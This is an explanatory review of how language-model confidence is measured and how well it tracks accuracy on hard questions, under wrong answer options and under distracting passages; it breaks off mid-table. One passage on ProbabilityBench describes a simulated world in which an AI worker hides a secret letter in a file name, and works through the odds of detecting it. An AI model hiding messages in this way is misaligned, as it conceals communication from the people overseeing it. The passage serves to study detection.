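# Does language model calibration hold up under distractors, long inputs and adversarial ambiguity?

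## What is calibration, and how is a model's confidence measured?

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about eighty of them, the service is well calibrated. The same standard applies to a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

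Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition formally:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition applies to groups of answers, not individual ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that a model satisfies it perfectly if it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right, even though its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

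Statisticians and psychologists had studied calibration for decades before Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks, though more accurate than those of ten years earlier, had become overconfident. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that models of up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that larger models were better calibrated.

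Most of those models had only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Chatbots get further training to follow instructions, which tends to damage calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points, but also widened the average gap between token-level confidence and accuracy from 6 points to 22.

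Recent surveys describe many methods but few settled results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, listed 35 methods or groups of methods, 22 of which need access to a model's internals or output probabilities. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found that calibration results were mixed and depended on the task, that models were usually overconfident, and that they had only a weak to moderate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

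### Getting a confidence out of a model

An image classifier outputs a probability for each item on a fixed list of classes, so its confidence can be read directly from its output. A language model answers in free text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that such an answer has no single probability, because many different strings express the same answer and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Researchers use three substitutes for this probability.

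Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a probability that the model writes out on request. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested the main ways of asking for it in *Just Ask for Calibration*. A one-stage prompt asks for an answer and a probability together. A two-stage prompt gets the answer first, then asks in a second message how likely it is to be correct. The prompt can also request several guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers keep the guess with the highest probability. Alternatively, the model picks a phrase such as "almost certain", and the researchers convert it to a number using a survey of how people read such phrases.

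This requires only sending and receiving text, so it works on any model that can follow the request. But the number depends on how one asks. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed their six models the same answers, once as the model's own reply and once as something the user had written, and asked for a confidence percentage. On average, the percentage was 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

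Token-level confidence comes from the probabilities the model computes while writing. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x)\cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\cdots P(w_T \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, and $w_1$ to $w_T$ are the answer's $T$ tokens in order. Long answers get low values because more probabilities are multiplied together. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which here gives 0.9. Paraphrase is harder to deal with, because the probability of a single answer is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

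Kadavath and colleagues got around this in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they printed lettered options and read the probability of each letter, which is a single token. For open questions, they used a measure they call P(True). The model first answers the question, then a second prompt shows it the question and that answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability of the token "True" is the model's confidence.

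Either way, researchers need access to the token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but for a closed model the provider has to supply them. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn them for its reasoning models, Google has switched them off for Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic never offered them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) documents the same trend across recent closed-model families. Token-level evidence therefore comes mostly from open-weight or older models.

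Sampling-based confidence puts the same question to the model repeatedly, with some randomness switched on, and counts how often the answers agree. In the version set out in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), the confidence of a main answer $c_0$, given $K$ further samples $c_1, \dots, c_K$, is

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{c_0 = c_k\}$$

that is, the share of all the answers that match the main one. A second model usually decides whether two differently worded answers mean the same. The method needs no access beyond text, and Tian and colleagues used it with ten samples to approximate the hidden probabilities of closed models. It costs as many complete answers as there are samples, which adds up when each answer comes with a long chain of reasoning. Researchers can also combine signals: *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling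 in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a measure that averages the stated confidence of those samples that voted with the majority.

Agreement between samples measures how often a model gives an answer, not how likely that answer is to be true. In an example from *Mind the Generation Process* (2025), a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight out of ten samples gets a confidence of 0.8. *TrAC* (2026) points out that an error repeated in every sample scores the same as a consistently correct answer.

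Agreement between samples can also understate a model's accuracy. A question asking for a prime number below ten has four right answers. If a model spreads its samples evenly over them, each answer appears only a quarter of the time, even though every sample is correct. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and better information can reduce it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that the standard calibration metrics do not distinguish between the two.

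They also stress that the signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A calibration result therefore applies only to the signal that was measured, and experiments are needed to determine which signal is most robust.

### Scoring the confidence

Every metric below uses two inputs for each question, a confidence $\hat{p}_i$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

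Overconfidence is the simplest, mean confidence minus mean accuracy:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative value means underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, an overconfidence of 9 points. An average like this can hide miscalibration, because too much confidence on some questions offsets too little on others.

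Expected calibration error (ECE) goes some way towards preventing that. One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin.

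The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. A model can bring its expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This does not minimize the Brier score, which also improves when the model gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

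That separation is discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a plain meaning. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}^{+} > \hat{p}^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{p}^{+} = \hat{p}^{-})$$

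where $\hat{p}^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $\hat{p}^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Only the ranking matters, so a model could add ten points to every confidence and keep the same AUROC.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 85 right. All its answers fall in one bin, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. With irrelevant text added to the questions, the model still gives 90% every time but gets only 70 right, so its ECE rises to 0.20. A second model has the same confidence and accuracy on the original questions and also drops to 70 right, but it lowers its confidence to 72% on each question, so its ECE is 0.02.

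| | Right out of 100 | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, clean questions | 85 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| First model, irrelevant text added | 70 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second model, irrelevant text added | 70 | 72% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

The irrelevant text hurt both models' accuracy equally. Only the second model's calibration held up.

The last column is 0.5 throughout because a constant confidence makes every pair a tie. The second model's 72% is a good estimate of its accuracy on the whole batch, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A third model also gets 70 right, but its confidence varies. It gives 90% on fifty questions and gets 45 of them right, and it gives 50% on the other fifty and gets 25 right. Its ECE is 0, its Brier score is 0.17 and its AUROC is about 0.74. If someone accepts only the answers given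 at 90%, nine in ten of those will be right.

### When calibration holds up

The irrelevant text in the example is one kind of load, which here means anything that makes a task more demanding. Difficulty adds load when questions need more knowledge or more reasoning steps. Distractors are wrong answer options, irrelevant or false passages, or misleading assertions added to the task. Length adds load when the model has to find or combine what it needs in a long input. Ambiguity adds load when a question has several readings or several correct answers, sometimes because someone wrote it to mislead.

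Calibration holds up under a load if the gap between confidence and accuracy is small both with and without the load. Accuracy may fall, as long as confidence falls with it. The gap has to be measured separately for each condition, because opposite errors can cancel out when results are pooled. Suppose a model answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions, all at 80% confidence, and gets 48 of the easy ones and 32 of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 80% and its pooled ECE is zero, yet it is underconfident by 16 percentage points on the easy questions and overconfident by 16 on the hard ones. Calibration is load-robust only if the gap stays small for each kind and level of load.

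A change in ECE alone can also mislead. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every answer and gets 85 out of 100 right, for an ECE of 0.15. Adding irrelevant text lowers its score to 70 out of 100 but doesn't change its confidence. ECE falls to 0, which looks like an improvement. Reporting mean confidence and accuracy side by side for each condition shows that accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same.

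### Traps in comparing ECE

ECE depends on the bins. Overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out in a wide bin, while many narrow bins leave few answers in each, so chance errors add up. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with the same number of answers in each, and *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports ECE with equal-count bins alongside ordinary ECE. Models also tend to state confidence in round numbers. On one test by Michael and colleagues, which asks for guesses at a person's age at death, the chat models rounded 91% of their confidences. When a large share of answers has a confidence of exactly 0.9, ECE depends on which of the two neighboring bins includes that value. Michael and colleagues put confidences of 1.0 in a separate bin.

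Papers also use different formulas for ECE. Tian and colleagues squared the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense scored the confidence in all four options of a question, while Kadavath and colleagues computed ECE from the top choice only. ECE figures from different papers may therefore measure different quantities, so it is safest to compare calibration with and without distractors, long inputs or ambiguity within a single study.

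Small samples inflate ECE. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times and found that with 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width, the measured error was systematically too large. This happens because ECE counts deviations in either direction as error, so chance deviations don't cancel out. If a bin holds 20 answers with a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone will move the observed accuracy by about 7 points on average. A study with 2,000 short inputs and 100 long ones could therefore report worse calibration on the long ones even if calibration was the same on both. Using equal numbers of questions in each condition removes most of this bias, and Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers reduce it further.

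The worked example has the same weakness. A model whose true accuracy is 72% will usually answer between 63 and 81 of 100 questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.02 doesn't prove that its calibration is nearly perfect. But the first model's gap of 0.20 is far too large to be due to chance.

Finally, ECE changes with accuracy even when confidence stays the same. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$, its ECE is $|a - q|$. If two overconfident models are always 95% confident, the more accurate one gets the better ECE, even though it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues reweight the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's, then recompute ECE. They compared larger with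 smaller open-weight models, and models with and without a reasoning mode. In some settings, more than half of the comparisons had a different winner after one of their corrections for accuracy.

The same reweighting can separate the effect of load on a single model's accuracy from its effect on the model's confidence. In the worked example, giving wrong answers on the clean questions twice their weight and right answers 0.70/0.85 of theirs lowers accuracy to 70% and raises the ECE to 0.20. The first model had the same ECE with irrelevant text, so the entire increase came from a loss of accuracy without a matching drop in confidence. The second model's ECE was 0.02, but it would have been 0.20 if its confidence had not fallen.

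## Does confidence fall enough when questions get harder?

Difficulty is the simplest condition to study because researchers don't have to add anything to the question. In most models tested so far, confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

Michael and colleagues ran the most direct test, and committed in advance to the analyses they would report. They tested six chat models: Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). They also tested five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3. The main measure was stated confidence. On most question sets, a model reasoned briefly, then gave its answer and a probability. The researchers kept only the questions that all 11 models had answered in a usable format.

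Averaging their results over the 11 models gives these figures:

| Question set | Task | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia, four options | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension, four options | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | 10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles, five options | 86 | 59% | 84% | 25 |
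| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 751 | 53% | 61% | 7 |
| HaluEval | Judging a given answer | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | 17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. This is the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have long documented in people. The study's overall figures, 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, depend on the mix of questions. If each of the six sets counts equally, confidence is 80% and accuracy is 73%.

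The models wrote their own answers on the other sets, but on HaluEval the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, and told each model that it had written them. GPT-o3's confidence in these answers averaged 54%, close to the 52% that were correct, while Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 96%.

The LSAT puzzles come from the admission test for US law schools, and the average accuracy of 59% combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each solved 95% or more, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, where guessing would give 20%, and their confidence averaged 78%. Average accuracy was therefore 59 points lower in the weaker group, but average confidence was only 16 points lower. All of the average overconfidence on this set comes from these seven models, whose confidence exceeded their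 accuracy by an average of 41 points. With only 86 puzzles, chance could move a model's accuracy by about 5 points, which is far too little to explain that gap.

In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3 got 88% of the reading questions right and 29% of the logic puzzles, but its average confidence was nearly the same on both, at 68% for the reading questions and 67% for the puzzles.

### LifeEval

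Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty while the task stays the same. The prompt describes an American by sex and an age already reached, such as a man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, depending on the question.

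US government life tables then give the true probability. They list the chance that a person of each sex who reaches a given age will die at that age. For a guess $k$ and an allowed error of $r$ years, the chance of being right is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the age already reached, $s$ is the sex, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that someone alive at age $a$ reaches age $i$. Each term of the sum is the chance of dying at one age, and the sum covers every age that would make the guess correct. The researchers compare the sum with the model's stated confidence, so the result doesn't depend on when any individual died.

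When the guess had to be within 20 years of the correct answer, the models' confidence averaged 80.5% and their true chance of being right was 92.0%. When it had to be within 1 year, confidence averaged 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. From the easiest version to the hardest, confidence fell by 46 points while the true chance fell by 82.

Michael and colleagues also computed a hard-easy coefficient for each model. They defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess is right, then measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. If a model guesses ages well, a coefficient of 0 means that its confidence falls as much as its chance of being right does. A coefficient of 1 means that its confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996.

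| LifeEval averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy coefficient | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The reasoning models and chat models guessed ages about equally well, so accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE. As the true chance of a correct answer fell by 10 points, the reasoning models lowered their confidence by roughly 8 points and the chat models by roughly 3.

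It is less clear that reasoning caused the difference. The reasoning models were mostly newer, and the two groups are not clearly separated. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.192, lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.327.

Some models may also have memorized the life tables, which are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3. These three models gave too few responses with no sign of memorization to support much of a conclusion. GPT-o3 gave only 36, and its coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412 on them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better check because it gave 692 such responses. Its coefficient on them was 0.177, compared with 0.598 for GPT-4o on 706. Claude Sonnet 3.7's advantage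 over GPT-4o therefore doesn't depend on memorization.

### When the question doesn't show how hard it is

A LifeEval prompt makes the difficulty of the question clear, since guessing an age at death to within one year is harder than guessing it to within twenty. Most hard questions don't come with this information, so a model has to estimate from its own attempt whether it is likely to be wrong.

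Claude Sonnet 3.7 was well calibrated on LifeEval, with an ECE of 0.040, but overconfident on the logic puzzles, where it gave 81% confidence and got 42% right, for an ECE of 0.39. Good calibration on LifeEval therefore shows that a model can lower its confidence when the odds visibly worsen, which is a much narrower skill than recognizing that its reasoning has failed.

A question that people find easy can still be hard for a model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family of four related prompts. The study measured only accuracy, but it shows that a model shouldn't be highly confident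 just because a question looks easy.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not make its confidence fall enough on harder questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained 10 open-weight models this way in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*. They found that on subjects outside the training data, the learned confidence mainly tracked how consistently a model gave the same answer. Consistency doesn't help identify errors that a model makes every time.

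### ProbabilityBench

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that also has exactly known probabilities, but models must work out what the odds depend on. It contains three simulated worlds, in which a program decides each outcome from a set of factors. The model reads a short memo that reveals some of the factors, then estimates the probability of an outcome. The outcomes are whether a scientific paper will be accepted, whether a company will default on its debts, and whether an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name, with one type in each world.

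Because the researchers wrote the rules, they can add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that would produce the same memo and compute the share that lead to the outcome. The file-name world is simple enough to do by hand. The worker hides the letter half the time, at a position that depends on the type of report. Otherwise every letter in the name is random. Suppose the memo narrows the secret down to eight letters, and the letter at the relevant position is one of them. A worker hiding the secret would produce that letter with probability 1/8, and a random name would contain it with probability 1/26. The probability that the worker hid the secret is then

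$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 76.5\%$$

Models have to infer the rule about positions from example memos with known outcomes, while ignoring eight irrelevant details in each memo, such as the month or the number of attachments.

To score a model, Dai and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probability $p^*$ and the reported probability $q$, averaged over cases:

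$$\text{KL} = p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{q} + (1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-q}$$

This measure is 0 when the reported and true probabilities are equal, and it grows quickly for confident mistakes. Reporting 90% gives a value of 0.04 when the truth is 80% and 0.51 when the truth is 50%. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel out, as they can in ECE.

The researchers compared 16 models, giving each 25 examples per case. Eight were ordinary generative models and eight were "decision models", which return the probability of an event directly. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. More expensive models were not consistently better. Decision models produced ten of the fourteen results that no other model beat on both price and the accuracy of its probabilities.

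A second experiment varied the number of examples, and adding examples sometimes made the probabilities worse. On paper acceptance, the average KL of the decision model Jev fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Based on the benchmark's published parameters, always reporting the average acceptance rate, 24.1%, would score about 0.36. With 50 examples, Luna's probabilities were therefore worse on average than that fixed answer, which ignores the memo. The effect of examples on Luna varied a lot, though, and both models improved on company defaults.

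ProbabilityBench has three difficulty levels, each hiding more of the relevant facts than the last. In the company world, for instance, even a perfect forecaster would be wrong about 3%, 11% or 17% of the time, depending on the level. But Dai and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with the true odds only at the middle level. Their results show how close current models come to those odds, but not how the models' confidence changes as questions get harder. Running the same comparison at all three levels would show that.

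### Very hard questions

Cases in LifeEval and ProbabilityBench are hard because the outcome is partly a matter of chance. An expert exam question, by contrast, has a definite answer that a model may not know. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025, contains 2,500 such questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center includes miscalibration on HLE among the six tests in its Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

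The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports accuracy and a calibration error based on stated confidence. This error is a root mean square (RMS). It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so these figures are not comparable with the ECEs above. The RMS error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so a model's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its RMS error. The last column below gives this upper limit.

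| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Upper limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second-ranked model, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
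| Top-ranked model, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

Higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence stays the same. Models that get less than 9% of answers right have errors of 69 to 89, and those that get more than 30% right have errors of 20 to 57. A model that gave every answer 92% confidence and got 46.4% right would have an error of about 46. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has that accuracy and an error of 51, so higher accuracy alone can explain its improvement over GPT-4o.

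The second-ranked model is as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is 20, and its confidence averaged 67% at most. A model can therefore reach the current level of accuracy with lower confidence on very hard questions, though most leading models don't. Calibration also hasn't improved steadily. In August 2025, when the best accuracy on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* was 25.3%, one model with an accuracy of 20.3% had an error of 34, which is lower than the top-ranked model's error in December 2026.

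The way the organizers chose the questions exaggerates overconfidence, at least for older models. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam made up of those 100 questions, it would have 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. The organizers didn't use newer models to select questions, so the distortion should be smaller for those models, unless they make the same mistakes as the older ones.

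Errors in the exam also make models look more overconfident than they are, because a confident right answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood. They corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. Errors in the key could therefore explain perhaps 10 points of overconfidence, a small part of the gap for most models in the table.

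Accuracy has since risen further. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%, but these scores don't measure confidence. The main leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 46.1% accuracy but doesn't list a calibration error for it.

### Accuracy and calibration on easier questions

Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration on factual questions. The best comparison comes from the 2024 and 2025 models that Michael and colleagues tested. Eight of the 11 models got between 83% and 86% of the BoolQ trivia right, but their ECEs ranged from 0.04 for GPT-o3 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B got only 69% right, yet its ECE of 0.17 was barely worse than those of the two Gemini models.

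GPT-o3's good result on BoolQ may be due more to its generally low confidence than to an ability to tell which questions are hard. Its average confidence was 83% on BoolQ, 82% on the logic puzzles, 76% on the reading questions and 83% on SciQ. On BoolQ, that was close to its accuracy of 86%, but it got 97% or more right on the other three. Scale AI found the same pattern in April 2025 on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems, where o3 was right 96.7% of the time with an average confidence of 84%. On the same problems, o4-mini, o3-mini and o1 were about as accurate but gave 99% or 100% confidence.

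## What do distractors do to a model's confidence?

Researchers have mostly studied two kinds of distractor, wrong answer options and passages of irrelevant or false text. Adding wrong options seems to improve calibration, but a list of options also helps the model by showing it the right answer. False passages seem to make calibration much worse, though the harm from a passage depends on whether it offers a rival answer.

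### Wrong answer options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models factual questions from three datasets. Each model answered every question twice, once in its own words and once by choosing between the right answer and three wrong ones, and stated its confidence each time. The most striking result was on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.14% to 73.42% with the options and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037.

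That doesn't show that GPT-4o resists distraction, because the options made the task easier. The right answer was always on the list, the prompt told the model so, and blind guessing would earn 25%. Suppose GPT-4o knew the 35.14% of answers that it gave unaided and guessed at random on the rest. Its accuracy would then be

$$0.3514 + 0.6486 \times 0.25 \approx 0.51$$

The other 22 points presumably came from partial knowledge. A model may recognize a name it couldn't recall, or know enough to rule out two of the wrong names.

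GPT-4o's confidence probably changed much less than its accuracy. As with the RMS error on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy and ECE together limit the possible mean confidence, which was at most 80% without the options and between 70% and 77% with them. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every level of confidence on the open questions, which is common on hard ones, its mean confidence there was about 80%. In that case, adding the options lowered its confidence by 3 to 10 points and raised its accuracy by 38 points, to about the level of its confidence. People rarely give a chatbot a list that contains the answer, so the ECE of 0.450 without options is the better guide to ordinary use.

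Large models answer most TriviaQA questions correctly without options, so adding options improved their accuracy less. Chhikara found that with options, GPT-4o's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.071 to 0.083 and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 0.025 to 0.048. Smaller models gained more from the options than large ones but remained badly calibrated.

A cleaner test would keep the right answer on the list and change only the wrong ones. Lee and Son (2026) used this design to measure accuracy in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. Models had to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. The researchers used the same 30 faulty sentences at every list length, from 4 to 100. For each faulty sentence and length, they drew 1,000 different sets of correct sentences, either from an easier pool or from a full pool that also included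 more complex ones.

| Model | 4 options, full pool | 100 options, easier pool | 100 options, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 98.8% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 95.1% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 80.0% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2% | 71.4% | 14.0% |

Guessing explains little of the drop. To remove its effect, Lee and Son rescale accuracy $A$ on $N$ options so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect:

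$$\frac{A - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

On this scale, EXAONE still falls from 75% to 13% on the full pool. GPT-4o's 73.42% on SimpleQA becomes 64.6%, which is still far above its accuracy without options. The kind of wrong option matters as much as the number. The first three models in the table did better with 99 easier sentences on the list than with three from the full pool. Tests with padding also suggested that prompt length was not the main cause.

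Under these conditions, some models stopped comparing the sentences and picked one near the top. With 100 options from the full pool, the share of HyperCLOVA X Think's answers in the first ten positions was 53 percentage points higher than the share of correct answers located there. A model that chooses this way should report a confidence close to chance. Lee and Son asked only for the number of the chosen sentence, so their results don't show whether any of the models would have reported such low confidence. Asking for a confidence as well, with everything else unchanged, would measure resistance to wrong options without the confound in Chhikara's comparison.

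### Irrelevant and false passages

Added passages usually reach a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents related to a question and puts them into the prompt. Search systems make mistakes, so the model often receives text that is useless or wrong.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how distracting passages affect a model's stated confidence. For each question, they took a passage that supports the right answer and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three kinds of distracting passages. Irrelevant passages had nothing to do with the question. Related passages covered the same people or subject but didn't contain enough information to answer it. Counterfactual passages supported a wrong answer. The model being tested then answered with either the supporting passage alone or with two distracting passages of the same kind added.

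The researchers ran this comparison on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over four question sets, and over runs with the supporting passage first, second and last, the results were:

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
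| Supporting passage only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
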